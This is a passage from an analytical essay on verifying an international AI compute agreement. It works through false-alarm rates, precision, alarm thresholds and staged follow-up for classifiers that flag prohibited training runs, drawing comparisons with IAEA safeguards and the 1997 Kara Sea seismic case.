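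Suppose the measurement error at a plant follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 kilograms. To keep the false-alarm probability at 1%, inspectors would raise an alarm only when at least 2.33 × 4 = 9.3 kilograms seem to be missing. If someone takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb by the IAEA's estimate, the apparent loss will exceed that limit only 37% of the time. Accepting a 5% false-alarm probability lowers the limit to 6.6 kilograms and raises the chance of detection to 64%. Better measurements would raise both detection chances.

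In 1977, the IAEA's advisers proposed numerical goals for detection and false alarms. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, notes that the advisers meant these goals as guidelines for planning and evaluation, not as requirements.

A verifier of AI jobs could not simply adopt the 1% figure, because the number of false alarms also depends on the number of tests. If inspectors ran one such test annually at each of 1,300 nuclear sites, they would expect 13 false alarms a year. Testing 10,000 computing jobs at the same rate would produce 100 false alarms.

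### One violation among 10,000 jobs

Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs a month, and one of them violates the agreement. The verifier's classifier has a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, which Rahman and Tajdari measured on 30-second windows of chip readings. These rates are probably optimistic, because nobody has measured them for whole jobs from network records, and a classifier that recognizes training would also flag small permitted training runs.

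**false alarms: 9,999 × 0.0306 ≈ 306**

**precision: 0.989 / (0.989 + 306) ≈ 0.3%**

The verifier would get about 307 alarms, and at most one would be real. The detection rate is already so high that improving it would hardly change the precision. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 jobs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 306 | 0.3% |
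| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 91% |

The table assumes that detection stays at 98.9%. In practice, a classifier that flags fewer permitted jobs usually misses more violations as well.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

An alarm with low precision can still be useful. If a missed violation would do enormous harm, it may be worth investigating hundreds of innocent jobs to find one violation. The verifier therefore has to weigh the harm from missed violations against the burden of investigating false alarms.

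Let p be the probability that a job is a violation, given the evidence. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a violation that an investigation would have found. Raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × F on average, and staying silent costs p × M. The verifier should raise an alarm when p × M is larger:

**p > F / (F + M)**

If missing a violation is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the verifier should investigate any job with more than a 1% chance of being a violation.

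To find p, the verifier combines the base rate, b, with the strength of the evidence. The likelihood ratio, L, measures this strength: it is the probability of seeing the evidence if the job is a violation, divided by the probability of seeing it if the job is permitted. The rule then becomes:

**L > (1 − b)/b × F/M**

If one job in 10,000 is a violation, the odds against a given job being a violation are 9,999 to 1 before the classifier is run. A flag from the classifier has a likelihood ratio of 0.989/0.0306, or about 32.

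| Cost of a missed violation, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Is one flag enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | No |
| 100 | 100 | No |
| 1,000 | 10 | Yes |

A single flag justifies an investigation only if missing a violation is more than about 309 times as bad as a false alarm. If violations were ten times rarer, that threshold would be about 3,100 times.

Setting the two costs, M and F, is as much a political judgment as a technical one. A government that fears advanced AI would set M very high, while a company that fears for its trade secrets would set F high. The parties would do better to agree on the ratio before the first alarm, because afterward each would know which value favored it.

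The base rate of violations is also uncertain, and it can change with the alarm threshold. Unlike earthquakes, violations might become more common under a higher threshold if operators learned that the verifier rarely investigated. The verifier should therefore keep the detection rate high enough to deter cheating, even if no violation has ever been found.

### Watching the same job for weeks

A training run on 1,000 H100s takes about 29 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so the verifier can examine it many times. Suppose the classifier gives one verdict a day, with the same error rates as before. If a single flag in 30 days were enough for an alarm, 61% of permitted month-long jobs would cause a false alarm, so repeated observation helps only if the verifier requires the verdicts to agree.

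How much it helps depends on whether the errors are independent from day to day. The middle columns below apply if they are. The last two apply if 1% of permitted jobs look like training every day, perhaps because they process requests in large, regular batches, while the remaining errors are random.

| Daily flags required, with no exceptions | False alarms, independent errors | Precision | False alarms, 1% always flagged | Precision |
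|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306 | 0.3% | 306 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9.4 | 9% | 104 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 77% | 100 | 1% |

If errors are independent from day to day, three days of observation nearly eliminate false alarms and lower detection only to about 97%. If the same jobs are misclassified every day, about 100 false alarms remain however long the verifier waits. Even if only one permitted job in 10,000 always looked like training, precision could not rise much above 50%. Missed violations can also persist, because a disguise that works one day will probably work the next.

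Seismologists have the same problem with stations that all lie in nearly the same direction from an event. Such stations can share an error, so adding more of them does little to correct it. The National Research Council's experts concluded from the Kara Sea case that analysts should avoid relying on stations grouped this way. Schweitzer and Kennett also warn that the usual assumption of unbiased, normally distributed errors can make a location seem more precise than it is.

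Power readings or storage records could explain more of these persistent errors than another day of the same traffic could. The verifier could also record the explanation for a service and stop flagging it, but would then have to check that the operator did not start training under that service's name.

Waiting is also risky. The prohibited run would take less than three days on 10,000 H100s, so an alarm that required three daily flags would come too late to stop it.

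### How many test runs a low rate requires

If the parties accepted one false alarm a year from a data center that runs 120,000 jobs a year, the classifier's false-alarm rate would have to be 1 in 120,000, or about 8 in a million. That is about 3,700 times lower than 3.06%.

To demonstrate such a rate, the verifier has to test the classifier on many jobs known to be permitted. Leber and Pibida (2020), in *False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems*, explain how to calculate the number for detectors that check people and cargo. The tester assumes that the detector is too error-prone and looks for evidence against this. If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of getting through n independent tests without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

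**(1 − 1/120,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 360,000**

That is as many tests as the data center runs jobs in three years, and none can raise a false alarm. If the tester allows one false alarm, the number rises to about 570,000. For a false-alarm limit of 1 in 1,000, which is common in US standards for radiation detectors, Leber and Pibida give 2,995 tests with no false alarms or 4,742 with one.

A classifier also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of exactly 1 in 120,000, it would pass the error-free test only 5% of the time, and with a tenth of that rate, about 74% of the time.

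Rahman and Tajdari's study included 537 runs of inference and non-AI work. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on them and all the runs had been independent, they could have shown only that the false-alarm rate was below about 0.6%. Test runs would need to be as varied as real jobs. Running one program 1,000 times would not provide 1,000 independent tests, because the classifier would probably repeat any mistake it made.

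Splitting the work between two classifiers could reduce the testing needed, but the saving depends on their errors being independent. If they were, and each classifier had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 346, both would flag the same permitted job only about once in 120,000 jobs. Supporting each rate separately would take only about 1,040 error-free tests, but these tests would not show that the errors were independent. Demonstrating the combined rate directly would still take about 360,000 jobs.

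### What each side pays

For an operator, the most serious harm from an investigation may be the exposure of confidential information. Inspectors may need to see code, model weights or customers' data to learn what a job was doing, and some inspectors may come from a rival country. Smith reports that the United States was itself reluctant to accept such inspections in 1997, when it rejected a proposal to let international observers monitor its weapons experiments in Nevada. Those experiments resembled the ones Russia said it was conducting on Novaya Zemlya.

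An investigation can also interrupt work. Pausing a job on 1,000 chips for two days wastes 48,000 chip-hours, and if the job runs a service, its users would lose access. If certain kinds of job persistently look like training, the same few operators would bear most of these losses. They would then have reason to avoid those job designs, even efficient and legal ones.

For the verifier, the main burden of false alarms is inspectors' time. At a 3.06% false-alarm rate, one busy data center running 120,000 jobs a year would produce about 3,670 false alarms. The IAEA carried out fewer field verification activities than that in all of 2024, just over 3,000 at more than 1,300 locations worldwide, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

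A false accusation can damage relations between governments and weaken public support for the agreement. The accused state may also suspect its accuser of having another motive. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya* reports that in September 1997 a Russian spokesman linked the accusations against Russia to the US Senate's debate on the test ban.

Finally, frequent false alarms can lower the detection rate, because people stop taking alarms seriously. Leber and Pibida call this alarm fatigue and note that researchers have linked it to patient deaths in hospitals. With a precision of 0.3%, an inspector who dismissed every alarm without checking it would be right 99.7% of the time but would miss every violation. An operator planning a violation could worsen alarm fatigue by running many harmless jobs that trigger alarms.

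### From a query to an inspection

Both nuclear systems have steps between an alarm and an accusation. Under the IAEA's rules, inspectors first try to find an innocent explanation for a discrepancy in a plant's records. If they cannot, it may become an "anomaly", a condition that might result from diversion or misuse. If the state's information remains inadequate, the agency can carry out a special inspection, but it must consult the state first. The test-ban treaty also provides for consultation, clarification and on-site inspection. It was not in force in 1997, so the United States could not use the treaty's inspections to resolve the Kara Sea case.

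A verifier of AI jobs could use four steps. The table starts with the 306 false alarms a month. The share of innocent jobs cleared at each of the first three steps, 90%, and the inspector's hours are both assumptions.

| Step | Innocent jobs examined | Hours per job | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck stored traffic, power and storage records | 306 | 1 | 306 |
| Ask the operator for an explanation | 31 | 8 | 245 |
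| Rerun part of the job on a secure cluster | 3.1 | 40 | 122 |
| Inspect the site | 0.3 | 400 | 122 |

The total is about 800 hours a month, compared with 122,000 if every alarm led directly to an inspection. If each of the first three steps wrongly cleared 2% of violations, 93% of them would still reach an inspection. About three in four inspected jobs would then be real violations.

Supporters of sensitive classifiers could reasonably conclude that frequent alarms are tolerable if following them up is a small burden. Under the threshold formula, a smaller burden per false alarm justifies investigating on weaker evidence. Rechecking stored records also reveals nothing new to the verifier's staff and does not interrupt the operator's work.

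But the savings depend on each step clearing most of the jobs that reach it. If 100 services always look like training in both traffic and power records, the first step will not clear them, and the verifier will have to question their operators every month. Questioning can also miss violations, because a dishonest operator can give a false answer. If the verifier accepted half of all false answers, fewer than half of violations would reach an inspection. The query is useful only if the operator has to supply something the verifier can check, such as a declaration made before the job began or a sample of work to rerun.

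The steps also take time. If each of the first three took ten days, a run on 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations before inspectors arrived. The verifier could shorten the steps for larger jobs. Alternatively, it could require the operator to save checkpoints and limit the job's chips during the inquiry, but that would again burden innocent operators.

Even with all four steps, the example produces about 3.7 unnecessary inspections a year, more than the one false alarm the parties had agreed to accept. The verifier would have to improve the classifier or the checks that follow it. It would also have to test the whole procedure, because testing each step separately would not reveal mistakes the steps share.

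When follow-up takes little effort, frequent internal flags are tolerable, but frequent accusations are not. The parties could limit flags according to the staff's capacity to check them, and accusations according to how many mistaken inspections the agreement can survive. In 1997, the correct location of the Kara Sea event was available within an hour and took almost no effort to check, but US officials protested to Moscow before they had resolved the conflicting evidence. The National Research Council's experts recommended using all available data and updating policymakers as new information arrives. Under an AI agreement, the verifier would need the authority to withdraw an alarm as soon as the evidence changed, without waiting for agreement from the officials who had acted on it.
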